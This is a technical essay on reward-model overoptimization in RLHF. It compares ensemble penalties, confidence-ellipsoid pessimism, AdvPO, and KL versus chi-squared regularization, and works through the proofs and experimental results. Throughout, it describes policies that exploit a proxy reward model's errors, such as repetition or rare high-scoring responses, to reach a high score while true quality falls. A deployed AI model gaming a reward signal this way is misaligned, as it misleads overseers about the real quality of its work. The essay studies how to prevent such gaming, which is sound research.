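The same can happen with a linear reward model. If a feature varies in only a few training pairs and the annotators got most of those pairs wrong, every member that trains to convergence learns the same wrong weight. If a feature such as repetition doesn't vary in any pair, the members disagree about it only as much as their random starting weights differ. Suppose these weights have a standard deviation of 0.01 and each repetition makes a response worse by 1 point. After t repetitions, the mean overrates the response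 by about t points, but the standard deviation between members is only about 0.01t. The UWO penalty at λ = 0.5 is then about 0.00005t², which is smaller than the error until the response contains about 20,000 repetitions. The penalty depends on the initialization, which has no effect on how much harm repetition does.

Five members are too few to give a reliable lower bound, even if their disagreement is realistic. Suppose that the true reward of a response is one more draw from the distribution that produced the members' scores. Each of the six values is then equally likely to be the lowest, so WCO overrates the response with probability 1/6. With K members the probability is 1/(K + 1), so reducing it to 1% takes 99 members. Even that falls short of the pessimism principle, under which the bound has to hold for all responses at once.

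Another problem with UWO is that it deducts a variance, while errors scale with the standard deviation. If the error is Gaussian with a known standard deviation σ, the lower bound in the bandit example would deduct 3σ. At λ = 0.5, UWO deducts 0.5σ², which is less than the bound requires when σ is below 6 points and more when σ is above 6.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train a policy against a 7-billion-parameter proxy reward model, without a KL penalty, and recorded how far the proxy reward exceeded the gold reward during training. On summaries of Reddit posts, the disagreement in an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise steadily with this gap, and using five such models did not help.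 Zhang and colleagues think the small models were not good enough at predicting preferences. The comparison may also be unfair to the ensemble, because the gap seems to be measured for the 7-billion-parameter proxy, while the ensemble's disagreement could at best reflect its own errors.

WCO and UWO therefore follow the form of the pessimism principle but lack its guarantee. They can still help if ensemble members tend to disagree more where the error is larger, which is a weaker condition than a bound. But Gleave and Irving found low correlations between disagreement and error for members that shared a pretrained model, so even this weaker condition may not hold, and only experiments can show whether the ensemble rules help.

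### Pessimism with preference data

For one kind of reward model, there is a version of the principle with a proof. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is linear, θᵀφ(x, y), with known features φ and unknown weights θ. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to n comparisons gives an estimate θ̂. How precise the estimate is depends on how much the two responses in each pair differ:

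Σ = cI + (1/n)·Σᵢ (φ(xᵢ, y⁺ᵢ) − φ(xᵢ, y⁻ᵢ))(φ(xᵢ, y⁺ᵢ) − φ(xᵢ, y⁻ᵢ))ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the pairs and c is a small constant that makes the matrix invertible. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true weights lie in the ellipsoid of all θ for which

√((θ − θ̂)ᵀΣ(θ − θ̂)) ≤ f.

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the compared responses often differed and wide where they seldom did. For a suitable c, the radius f shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and grows with the number of features. It also grows steeply with the range of the rewards, because the sigmoid is almost flat for large gaps. When one response nearly always wins, the comparisons give little information about how much better it is. If rewards can range from −5 to 5, f is about 38 times what it would be for rewards close to zero.

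The pessimistic value of a policy is its average reward under the worst θ in the ellipsoid. Write m for the average features of the policy's responses minus a fixed reference vector v. Any θ in the ellipsoid can be written as θ̂ + Σ^(−1/2)u, with u no longer than f. The average reward is lowest when u points in the direction opposite to Σ^(−1/2)m, which gives

Ĵ(π) = mᵀθ̂ − f·√(mᵀΣ⁻¹m).

The second term is the counterpart of Γ for a whole policy. For example, suppose there are two features, accuracy and repetition, that f = 0.1, and that Σ is diagonal with entries 1 for accuracy and 0.01 for repetition. The repetition entry is small because the compared responses hardly varied in how much they repeat. A policy that raises accuracy by 1 and leaves repetition unchanged has a penalty of 0.1. If it also raises repetition by 1, the penalty is 0.1·√(1 + 1/0.01), or about 1.0.

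The reference vector v is needed because comparisons determine only differences between rewards. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so no number of comparisons can determine the weight of the first feature. The reward of either response on its own is therefore completely uncertain, though its reward relative to the other is not. Choosing (1, 0) as v cancels the first feature and leaves a modest penalty for the response (1, 1). For any given θ, subtracting v changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so it affects the penalty but not which policy is best under that θ. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as v. Eisenstein and colleagues' alignment of ensemble members serves a similar purpose, since it also measures rewards relative to a typical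 response.

The three-line proof works for policies as well as arms, so the chosen policy's value falls short of the optimal policy's by at most twice the optimal policy's penalty. The proof requires only that the true θ lie inside the ellipsoid, which makes the lower bound valid for all policies simultaneously, including the one training finds. Nothing comparable ensures that the true reward lies within the range of an ensemble's predictions.

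Zhu and colleagues also construct a four-action problem in which the policy that maximizes the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons of the same kind are collected. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

The proof requires fixed features, but the features of a neural reward model change as it trains. For such models, Zhu and colleagues suggest either approximate methods from offline reinforcement learning or a regularizer, like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, that keeps the policy close to the original one. They see their analysis as a theoretical rationale for such regularizers, which would make the KL penalty a substitute for pessimism.

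### The worst case per response and per policy

Zhu and colleagues look for one worst reward function for the whole policy. Jiang and Xie do the same in a general method that keeps every value function consistent with the data and judges each policy by the one least favorable to it. WCO instead picks the least favorable member anew for each response. This is stricter. For every response y and every member j,

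min_i r_i(x, y) ≤ r_j(x, y).

Averaging both sides over the policy's responses gives E[min_i r_i] ≤ E[r_j]. Since this holds for every j, it holds for the member with the lowest average:

E[min_i r_i] ≤ min_i E[r_i].

The two sides can be far apart. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, member 1 scores them 4 and 0, and member 2 scores them 0 and 4. The policy scores 0 under WCO, although both members give it an average of 2. If either member is right about both responses, the policy's true value is 2 and WCO underrates it by 2 points.

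Guarding against the worst member for the whole policy leads to a surprisingly mild rule. The objective is to maximize min_i E[r_i] − β·KL(π‖π_ref). The lowest of several averages is also the lowest value of Σ w_i·E[r_i] over all weights w_i that are nonnegative and sum to one. For a finite set of responses, the objective is then concave in π and linear in the weights, so the order of the maximum and the minimum can be reversed. The best policy is therefore proportional to

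π_ref(y|x)·exp(Σ w_i·r_i(x, y)/β)

for one particular set of weights. In other words, the policy trains on a weighted mean of the members, with the same weights for all prompts and responses.

This protects against a single faulty member. If the policy exploits that member's errors, the member's average rises above the others and its weight falls, possibly to zero. The rule is weaker if the members have different faults. Suppose there are five kinds of bad response and each member overrates a different kind by 10 points. A policy that produces all five kinds equally often gains 2 points from every member, and no choice of weights removes this gain. The extra strictness of WCO does remove it, because four of the five members score each bad response correctly.

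With the confidence ellipsoid, the penalty also depends on whether it is computed for the whole policy or for each response. Suppose the policy from the earlier example raises accuracy by 1, but half of its responses have one more repetition than the reference and the other half have one fewer. The average repetition is unchanged, so the penalty for the whole policy is 0.1. Computing the penalty for each response and then averaging gives 1.0. If the reward is linear in repetition, the smaller penalty is right, because an error in the weight overrates one half of the responses by as much as it underrates the other half. But if both too much and too little repetition make a response worse, and the features do not capture this, the errors do not cancel and a penalty of 0.1 is too small.

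### AdvPO

Zhang and colleagues turned whole-policy pessimism into a training method for language models, called Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO). It needs only one reward model. The output of the network's last hidden layer serves as φ(x, y), and the weights θ̂ of the final layer turn it into a score. AdvPO looks for the policy that solves

max over π, min over θ of { E_π[θᵀφ(x, y)] − E[θᵀφ(x, y₀)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) },

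where y₀ is a reference response to the same prompt, such as the one that annotators preferred, and θ has to satisfy (θ − θ̂)ᵀM(θ − θ̂) ≤ b². The reference responses play the part of the vector v. Because they answer the same prompts, they also cancel any offset C(x).

The inner minimum has an exact solution. Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus those of the reference responses. The reward for each response is then

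θ̂ᵀφ(x, y) − b·φ(x, y)ᵀM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

The deduction depends on where the policy as a whole has moved. A response receives a penalty if its features point in the same poorly covered direction as g, and a bonus if they point the opposite way. Penalizing each response separately would instead deduct b·√(φᵀM⁻¹φ), which is never negative.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their AdvPO objective is less conservative than such a per-response penalty, using the fact that the length of an average of vectors is at most the average of their lengths. The proof assumes that both penalties use the same uncertainty estimate and the same b, so it does not cover ensembles, whose disagreement is a different quantity. A per-response penalty with a smaller b could also be just as mild overall.

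The guarantee behind AdvPO is also weaker than that of Zhu and colleagues. It assumes an infinitely wide network and includes an error term that AdvPO omits. The matrix M sums φφᵀ over single responses, whereas Σ uses the feature differences within pairs. In the example with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), the first feature would count as well covered under M, although the comparisons give no information about its weight. Zhang and colleagues treat b² as a hyperparameter and try the values 1, 5, 10 and 15, rather than computing b from a confidence level. In practice, AdvPO therefore has a penalty weight to tune, like UWO.

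The first test of AdvPO used a gold reward model, no KL penalty (β = 0), and a proxy trained with 30% of its labels flipped. Under PPO, the gold reward rose and then fell. AdvPO avoided the fall, and its policy stayed at a small KL divergence from the starting model. A KL penalty also keeps the divergence small, so this experiment does not show whether the uncertainty estimate contributed anything that a positive β would not have.

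In the main experiments, the reward models learned from human preferences. The policies had 7 billion parameters and trained on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) or on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with summaries. GPT-4 compared the methods' responses to 200 HH prompts and 100 TL;DR prompts, judging each pair in both orders. Three people decided the pairs for which it called a tie or gave conflicting verdicts. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost, and the rest were ties.

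| Opponent | HH: won / lost | TL;DR: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| Per-response penalty with AdvPO's uncertainty estimate | 36.0 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| Per-response penalty, ensemble of three 3B models | 43.0 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |
| Per-response penalty, ensemble of five adapters | 65.5 / 19.0 | 84 / 16 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

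AdvPO won more often than it lost against every opponent, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to pessimism. On TL;DR, it led PPO by 57 points but PPO with reference responses by only 16, and with 100 prompts the standard error of the smaller lead is almost 10. AdvPO without reference responses trailed the full method by as much as plain PPO did. Most of the gain on TL;DR therefore seems to come from the reference responses. For a fixed reward model, they only subtract a constant from the reward for each prompt, which does not change the optimal policy, though it may well make PPO train better. On HH, where the reference responses vary in quality, adding them to PPO made little difference, and AdvPO led both versions by 10 or 11 points, with a standard error of about 5.

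The table also does not isolate the effect of choosing between whole-policy and per-response pessimism. The per-response penalty with AdvPO's own uncertainty estimate comes closest, but that method was apparently trained without reference responses. The fair comparison would be with AdvPO without them, which Zhang and colleagues do not report. The three-model ensemble was at a further disadvantage because its members had 3 billion parameters each, compared with 7 billion for AdvPO's reward model.

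Zhang and colleagues did not tune the KL penalty for the PPO baseline. They set β to 0.05 and report no other values, although they tried four values of b² for AdvPO. They do not state the weight of the ensemble penalties or how they chose it. They also selected the final policies for PPO and AdvPO differently. For PPO, they kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts. Because the proxy reward keeps rising during overoptimization, this rule can easily select a policy that has already become worse. For AdvPO, they chose a checkpoint with a high reward whose uncertainty was not increasing. AdvPO thus had a form of early stopping that PPO lacked, and its lead might shrink or vanish against PPO with a single reward model and a well-chosen β.

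## What a KL penalty already protects against

A KL penalty limits the harm a wrong reward model can cause, without estimating where the reward model is uncertain. It does this by penalizing the policy for making any response, good or bad, more likely than it is under the reference policy. The degree of protection depends on the penalty coefficient β and on how large the reward model's errors can be.

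### How far the optimal policy can move

Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under π_ref by exp(r/β)/Z(x). The numerator lies between 1 and exp(1/β), and so does Z(x), which is the numerator's average over the responses of π_ref. Therefore

exp(−1/β) ≤ π_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(1/β).

This holds for any reward model with scores in that range, however wrong it is. The ratio approaches its upper limit when one very rare response has a reward of 1 and all others have 0.

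The same reasoning limits the total harm. Training multiplies the odds of producing a response from any given set, such as all the bad ones, by at most k = exp(1/β), which raises the probability by at most (√k − 1)/(√k + 1). If the true reward also lies between 0 and 1, its average can't rise or fall by more than this amount. The last column of the table shows what happens to a response that π_ref gives once in a million times, if the reward model scores it 1 and everything else 0.

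| β | exp(1/β) | Largest change in average true reward | New probability of the one-in-a-million response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.245 | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.987 | 2.2% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 1.000 | 100% |

At β = 1, the average true reward can change by at most 0.245, whether the reward model is perfect or wrong about everything. At β = 0.01, the limit is too loose to be useful, because even a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under π_ref could make up more than 99.9% of the optimal policy's output.

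If the rewards have a range of R instead of 1, the factor becomes exp(R/β). With the β of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used for UWO, scores spanning several points would make the factor even larger than in the last row.

### Plain reward estimates under a strong penalty

One consequence of the bound is that the KL-regularized problem can be solved without pessimism, as *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves. The paper's offline method fits a reward model r̂ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood and returns the policy proportional to π_ref·exp(r̂/β). The paper calls this greedy because it subtracts nothing from the estimated reward for uncertainty, though the policy is still random.

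The proof relies on an inequality for the loss in the regularized objective, E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), compared with the best possible policy:

loss ≤ (1/β)·E_π'[(r̂ − r)²].

Here r is the true reward and π' is some policy between the learned one and the optimal one, with the same exponential form. The data show how accurate r̂ is on the responses they contain, but not on those of π'. However, π' gives no response more than exp(1/β) times its probability under π_ref. So if the data cover π_ref well, they also cover π', though coverage may be worse by up to that factor. For bandits without a KL penalty, the best policy always picks one arm, and no such limit exists.

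The loss depends on the square of the error because the objective is flat near its maximum. Suppose π_ref gives two equally good responses equally often, β is 1, and r̂ rates one of them 0.1 higher. The policy then picks that response 52.5% of the time and loses about 0.00125. An error of 0.2 would make the loss about four times as large. Since the error of r̂ typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which theorists call a fast rate. Halving the loss therefore takes twice as much data. Without the KL term, the loss in standard results shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data.

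### Why the guarantee is empty at small β

For preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, Wu and colleagues' offline theorem guarantees a loss of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if the number of comparisons is at least

(6/β)·exp(2/β + 1)·C·log(N/δ)/ε.

N is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. C measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from π_ref, and it equals 1 if the data match π_ref exactly. The exponent contains 2/β instead of 1/β. For a more general preference model that does not assign each response a score, the exponent rises to 8/β.

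With C = 1, a thousand candidate reward functions, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 24,000 comparisons at β = 1, which is a realistic dataset. It requires 16 trillion at β = 0.1 and about 2 × 10⁹² at β = 0.01. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so plain estimates might still work at small β with fewer comparisons, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

Wu and colleagues tested their approach only at β = 1, where the likelihood ratio never exceeds 2.7. Their simulations had six possible actions and collected new comparisons during training. The greedy method's total loss was only slightly higher than that of methods that add a bonus for uncertainty to encourage exploration.

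### Pessimism on top of the KL penalty

Pessimism can greatly reduce the number of samples that a small β requires. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) subtracts an error bound Γ, like the one in the bandit proof, from the estimated reward and then uses the result in the usual exponential formula. The number of samples needed then grows in proportion to 1/(βε), multiplied by a measure of how well the data cover the optimal policy. The exponential factor no longer appears explicitly in the sample requirement, although it can return through the coverage term.

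Pessimism helps because it makes every error an underestimate. The earlier inequality involves an unknown policy π' between the learned and the optimal policy. If r̂ overrates some responses, moving from the optimal policy toward the learned one raises their probability, so errors may be larger under π' than under the optimal policy. After the subtraction, the same move shifts probability away from the responses with the largest errors, because those are now the most underrated. The average squared error is therefore highest at the optimal policy, and only that policy's responses need good coverage.

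This can be a large reduction. Suppose the best responses together make up 1% of what π_ref produces. Then Z(x) is at least 1% of exp(r_max/β), where r_max is their reward, so the optimal policy makes no response more than 100 times as likely as it is under π_ref, however small β is. The bound of Wu and colleagues still contains exp(2/β), because their method has to guard against a reward model that favors a far rarer response.

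Wu and colleagues describe their requirement as single-policy coverage, since the data have to cover only π_ref. A later paper, *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), lists their result among those that require all-policy coverage. The two descriptions are compatible, because data that cover π_ref also cover every candidate policy up to the exponential factor.

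Pessimism cannot help if good responses are extremely rare. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any coverage coefficient C* between 2 and exp(1/(4β)), there is a problem on which every method requires on the order of C*/(βε) samples, once ε is small enough. The upper end of this range is about 12 at β = 0.1 and about 72 billion at β = 0.01.

### Divergences that need no pessimism

The KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences, defined by

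D_f(π‖π_ref) = E[f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))],

where the average runs over the responses of π_ref and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For KL, f(z) = z·log z. For the chi-squared divergence, f(z) = (z − 1)²/2. What matters is how quickly the price of additional probability rises with the ratio z. Its rate of increase is the second derivative of f, which is 1/z for KL and 1 for chi-squared. Under KL, the price thus climbs more and more slowly as a response moves away from its original probability.

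Zhao and colleagues prove a fast rate for plain estimates, without pessimism or any condition on coverage, when the function f that defines the divergence is strongly convex. This means that its second derivative never falls below some α > 0. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/(αβε). The loss depends only on the average squared error over the responses of π_ref, which can be measured directly from the data. They explain that such a penalty keeps both the learned and the optimal policy close enough to π_ref.

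Their simulations are consistent with this. In a linear bandit problem, they varied how often the data contained good arms. With a KL penalty, poor coverage led to a persistently larger loss, while with a chi-squared penalty the differences nearly vanished given enough data. A test on images of handwritten digits showed a similar pattern, except that the gap under KL also closed as the data grew. They did not test language models.

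The protection also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the responses of π_ref and mainly penalizes the policy for making them less likely. Suppose one rare response has an estimated reward of 1 and all others have 0. With a forward KL penalty at β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the rare response about 90% of the time, no matter how rare it was under π_ref, so no bound on the likelihood ratio can depend on β alone. In their paper on the forward KL, Zhao and colleagues still obtain a fast rate under single-policy coverage by combining it with pessimism, but the slow rate returns when the regularization is weak.

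### Success by the regularized objective

All these guarantees measure success by E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), or its counterpart for another divergence, at a fixed β. They bound the gap between the learned policy and the best policy under that objective, which is not the policy with the highest true reward. By a standard inequality, the best regularized score exceeds that of π_ref by at most 1/(8β). This makes the optimum easy to approach at β = 1, where a method that ignored the data and returned π_ref would already be within 0.125 of it.

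The guarantee implies a bound on true reward. If a policy is within ε of the regularized optimum, its average true reward is at most ε + β·KL(π⁺‖π_ref) below that of any other policy π⁺. Suppose π⁺ always gives a good response that π_ref produces 1% of the time, so its KL is log 100, or 4.6 nats. At β = 1 the shortfall could be as large as 4.6 + ε, which is no restriction when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At β = 0.01 and ε = 0.05 it is at most 0.096, but in that setting the theorem of Wu and colleagues requires 2 × 10⁹² comparisons.

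Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, also objects to this measure of success, but for a different reason, which is that it makes plain estimates look worse than they are. The regularized loss equals β·KL(π̂‖π_β), where π̂ is the learned policy, so it reaches zero only when every probability is right. A reward model may rank the best response first long before that. Kang proves that the number of comparisons needed to find the best response grows only with log(1/ε). The proof assumes that the best response beats every other response π_ref can produce by a fixed margin, under every candidate reward function. That is hard to believe for language, where changing a comma produces a different response of almost the same quality.

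### Why chi-squared tracks the error better

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure success by true reward, and they conclude that KL is too weak a penalty. Their argument concerns how an error measured on the responses of π_ref carries over to another policy. Let e be the root mean square error of the reward model under π_ref, after removing any offset. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under a policy π is at most

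e·√C_π, with C_π = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

C_π is a coverage coefficient, and it equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence. Suppose that training maximizes the estimated reward minus β·C_π. The estimate can overrate a policy by e·√C_π, but the penalty takes back β·C_π, and for large C_π the penalty is bigger. The difference is never more than e²/(4β), whichever policy training finds. The learned policy's true reward is therefore below that of any comparison policy π⁺ by at most

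e·√C_π⁺ + β·C_π⁺ + e²/(4β).

With the best β, e/(2√C_π⁺), this equals 2e·√C_π⁺, which is twice the uncertainty of the comparison policy and has the same form as the 2Γ bound for bandits. A chi-squared penalty can thus implement pessimism with a single reward model and no confidence bounds.

KL does not control C_π in this way. For example, a policy could copy π_ref 99% of the time and otherwise give one response whose probability under π_ref is 10⁻²⁰. Its KL would be only 0.4 nats, but its coverage coefficient would be about 10¹⁶.

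Huang and colleagues' method combines both divergences with equal weight. For rewards between 0 and 1, this limits the optimal policy's ratio π/π_ref to 1 + 1/β instead of exp(1/β). At β = 0.01, the limits are 101 and 2.7 × 10⁴³, respectively.

They illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses. A safe response has a probability of 1/2 under π_ref and a reward of 0.5. A good response with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0 each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The fourth response has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. For large n, there is a 14% chance that neither the good nor the bad response appears in the data. The fitted reward model may then mix up their rewards and give the bad response a reward of 1. The table shows the consequences for n = 1,000. The loss is how far a policy's true reward falls below that of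 always giving the safe response.

| β | KL: probability of bad response | KL: loss | KL plus chi-squared: probability of bad response | KL plus chi-squared: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.189 | 0.1% | 0.218 |
| 0.145 | 3.0% | 0.030 | 0.2% | 0.063 |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 0.478 | 0.5% | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.500 | 2.4% | 0.012 |

Under KL alone, the loss is only 0.030 at β = 0.145 but very large at β = 0.05. With the chi-squared term, the loss stays small even at β = 0.01. Huang and colleagues present the example as one in which no β works well for KL, but their calculation covers only β up to 1/(2·log n), which is 0.072 here. At β = 1/log n, which is 0.145 here, the loss under KL shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. For the claim about every β, they refer to a more elaborate construction in their appendix. The simple example still shows that KL works well over a much narrower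 range of β, which is a serious drawback when each value requires its own training run.

The best β for chi-squared regularization depends on C_π⁺ and e, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data. The penalty also depends only on the ratio π/π_ref, so it treats every rare response as uncertain, even one that the reward model can score accurately based on similar responses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some other methods have guarantees based on tighter measures of coverage, which account for the structure of the reward functions. An ensemble could in principle also distinguish rare responses that it can score accurately from those it can't, if its members agree on familiar kinds of response and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

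### Errors without a limit

The likelihood-ratio bound needs rewards with a limited range. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards without that limit, writing the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than exp(−ct) for every c > 0. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under π_ref, a policy can reach any average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from π_ref.

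Suppose the reward of a response from π_ref exceeds t with probability 1/t², for t of at least 1. Responses above t then have an average reward of 2t. A policy that gives such responses with a total probability of 5/t, and otherwise behaves like π_ref, raises its average reward by about 10. Its KL divergence from π_ref is 0.04 nats for t = 1,000 and 0.00007 nats for t = 1,000,000. If the reward instead exceeded t with probability exp(−t), the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats at both values of t.

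No β can prevent this, because the normalizing constant Z(x) is infinite for every β and the KL-regularized objective therefore has no maximum. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy also gains almost no true reward, so nearly all of the increase in proxy reward comes from the reward model's error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They do not prove that training finds such policies, and they think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing.

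The KL penalty is enough under more favorable assumptions. If the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward is unbounded above, lowering β toward zero raises the average true reward without limit. The Gaussian noise that Gao and colleagues considered is one such case. However, Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems not to hold in practice.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normal. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous. Because random samples seldom reach the extremes, they used an adversarial method to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.24, while the chat model's responses averaged 0.33,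 but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. These tests measured rewards rather than errors, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

A conservative ensemble rule would not necessarily help with heavy tails. If five members had independent errors like those in the example, all five errors would exceed t with probability 1/t¹⁰. The smallest error would still be heavy-tailed, so WCO would have the same problem. Clipping a single reward model's score to a fixed range removes this problem.

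### The KL penalty as early stopping

The theory describes the exact optimum for a given β, whereas PPO moves toward it step by step. Gao and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies with several KL penalties, using a proxy reward model of the same size. A larger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, but runs with different penalties, or with none, had about the same gold reward at the same KL. In their setup, the penalty therefore acted like early stopping.

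At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues could not explain why PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

If the finding holds more generally, tuning β can only select a point on a fixed curve of gold reward against KL. The best β would then give about the same gold reward as the best checkpoint of a run with β = 0. Its practical advantage is that the policy settles near the peak of the curve, so it matters less exactly when training ends. An ensemble that raised the peak would reach a higher gold reward than tuning β alone could.

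The link between KL and quality also appears in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to PPO, d·(a − b·log d) with d = √KL, also describes these methods, with GPT-4-judged win rates in place of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. This evidence does not include a comparison of runs with and without a penalty at the same KL. In the same experiments, policies with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. Adding a correction for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not reduce overoptimization.

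## When an ensemble penalty equals a stronger KL penalty

Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) subtracts λσ² from the ensemble mean μ, so responses get lower rewards when the ensemble members disagree about them. But if the variance rises in proportion to the mean, the penalty only shrinks every difference between rewards by the same factor. Halving these differences has the same effect as doubling the KL coefficient β, so in this case the ensemble penalty is equivalent to a larger β.

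### The redundancy condition

The optimal policy for the UWO reward is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp((μ − λσ²)/β).

Training on the ensemble mean with a different coefficient β′ leads to π_ref·exp(μ/β′) instead. The two policies are identical exactly when, for each prompt, their exponents differ by an amount that is the same for every response, because Z(x) cancels such an amount. Solving for the variance gives

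σ²(x, y) = a·μ(x, y) + c(x), with β′ = β/(1 − λa) and λa < 1.

The intercept c(x) may differ between prompts, but the slope a must be the same for all of them. This follows easily from the closed-form optimum, though it does not seem to have been published as a theorem.

For example, at λ = 0.5 and a = 1, UWO with β = 0.1 has the same optimum as the mean with β = 0.2. The two objectives also rank all policies in the same order, including those that have not reached the optimum, because substituting the condition into the UWO objective gives (1 − λa) times the objective for the mean at β′, minus a constant.

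If λa equals 1, all responses to a prompt have the same UWO reward and the optimal policy is π_ref. If λa exceeds 1, UWO gives the highest reward to the responses with the lowest means, and no positive KL coefficient can reproduce this. If the slope a is negative, ensemble members agree more about high-scoring responses, and UWO acts like a weaker KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues set λ = 1/(2β), which makes the equivalent coefficient 2β²/(2β − a). When a is positive, no β that keeps λa below 1 can bring this coefficient below 2a.

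If the slope differs between prompts, UWO amounts to a separate KL coefficient for each prompt, which a single β cannot reproduce. Separate coefficients may be useful if the reward models are less reliable on the prompts with steep slopes.

The same derivation works for other rules. A rule that deducts d from the mean is redundant when d = aμ + c(x) with a < 1, and β′ is then β/(1 − a). When the variance is linear in the mean, the standard deviation generally isn't, so UWO can be redundant for an ensemble even when worst-case optimization (WCO) is not.

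Best-of-n depends only on the order of the candidates, so a rule that shrinks the rewards without changing their order picks the same response as the mean for any n. In Coste and colleagues' best-of-n runs with noisy labels, the mean overoptimized but WCO and UWO did not, so those two rules must have reordered some candidates.

### Disagreement as a measure of distance

At the optimum, log(π/π_ref) equals the reward divided by β, minus log Z(x), so a variance that is linear in the mean is also linear in this log-ratio. If σ² rises by k for each unit of log(π/π_ref), the KL penalty subtracts β per unit and the variance penalty subtracts another λk. Together they act like a single KL penalty with coefficient β′ = β + λk.

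Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a similar link to justify an ensemble penalty in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. They argue that the KL penalty should measure the distance from the policy that produced the training data. That policy is unknown, because the data may come from several models and from people. A reward model should be uncertain about responses that are rare in its data, so they substitute the ensemble's standard deviation for the unknown distance and penalize it alongside the usual KL penalty.

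Rarity is not the same as the log-ratio, though. Suppose the variance equals −k·log π_ref(y|x) plus a constant, so that members disagree more about rarer responses. The UWO optimum is then proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(1 + λk/β)·exp(μ/β).

If two responses have the same mean score and one is ten times as common as the other under π_ref, training on the mean keeps their ratio at 10 to 1 for every β. With λ = 0.5, k = 0.1 and β = 0.1, UWO raises it to about 32 to 1. UWO thus favors common responses more strongly than π_ref does, which a KL penalty alone never does.

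The closest published result to the redundancy condition comes from general offline reinforcement learning. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, compare penalties on uncertainty with penalties on the distance from the data policy π̂. For a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1, let u(y) ≤ 1 be the uncertainty about response y. The average uncertainty of a policy π is

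Σ π(y)·u(y) = Σ π̂(y)·u(y) + Σ (π(y) − π̂(y))·u(y).

The first sum does not depend on π. The second is at most the total variation distance between π and π̂, which is the amount of probability that π has moved. Replacing the second sum with this upper bound turns the uncertainty penalty into a distance penalty. In effect, this assumes that every response that gains probability is maximally uncertain.

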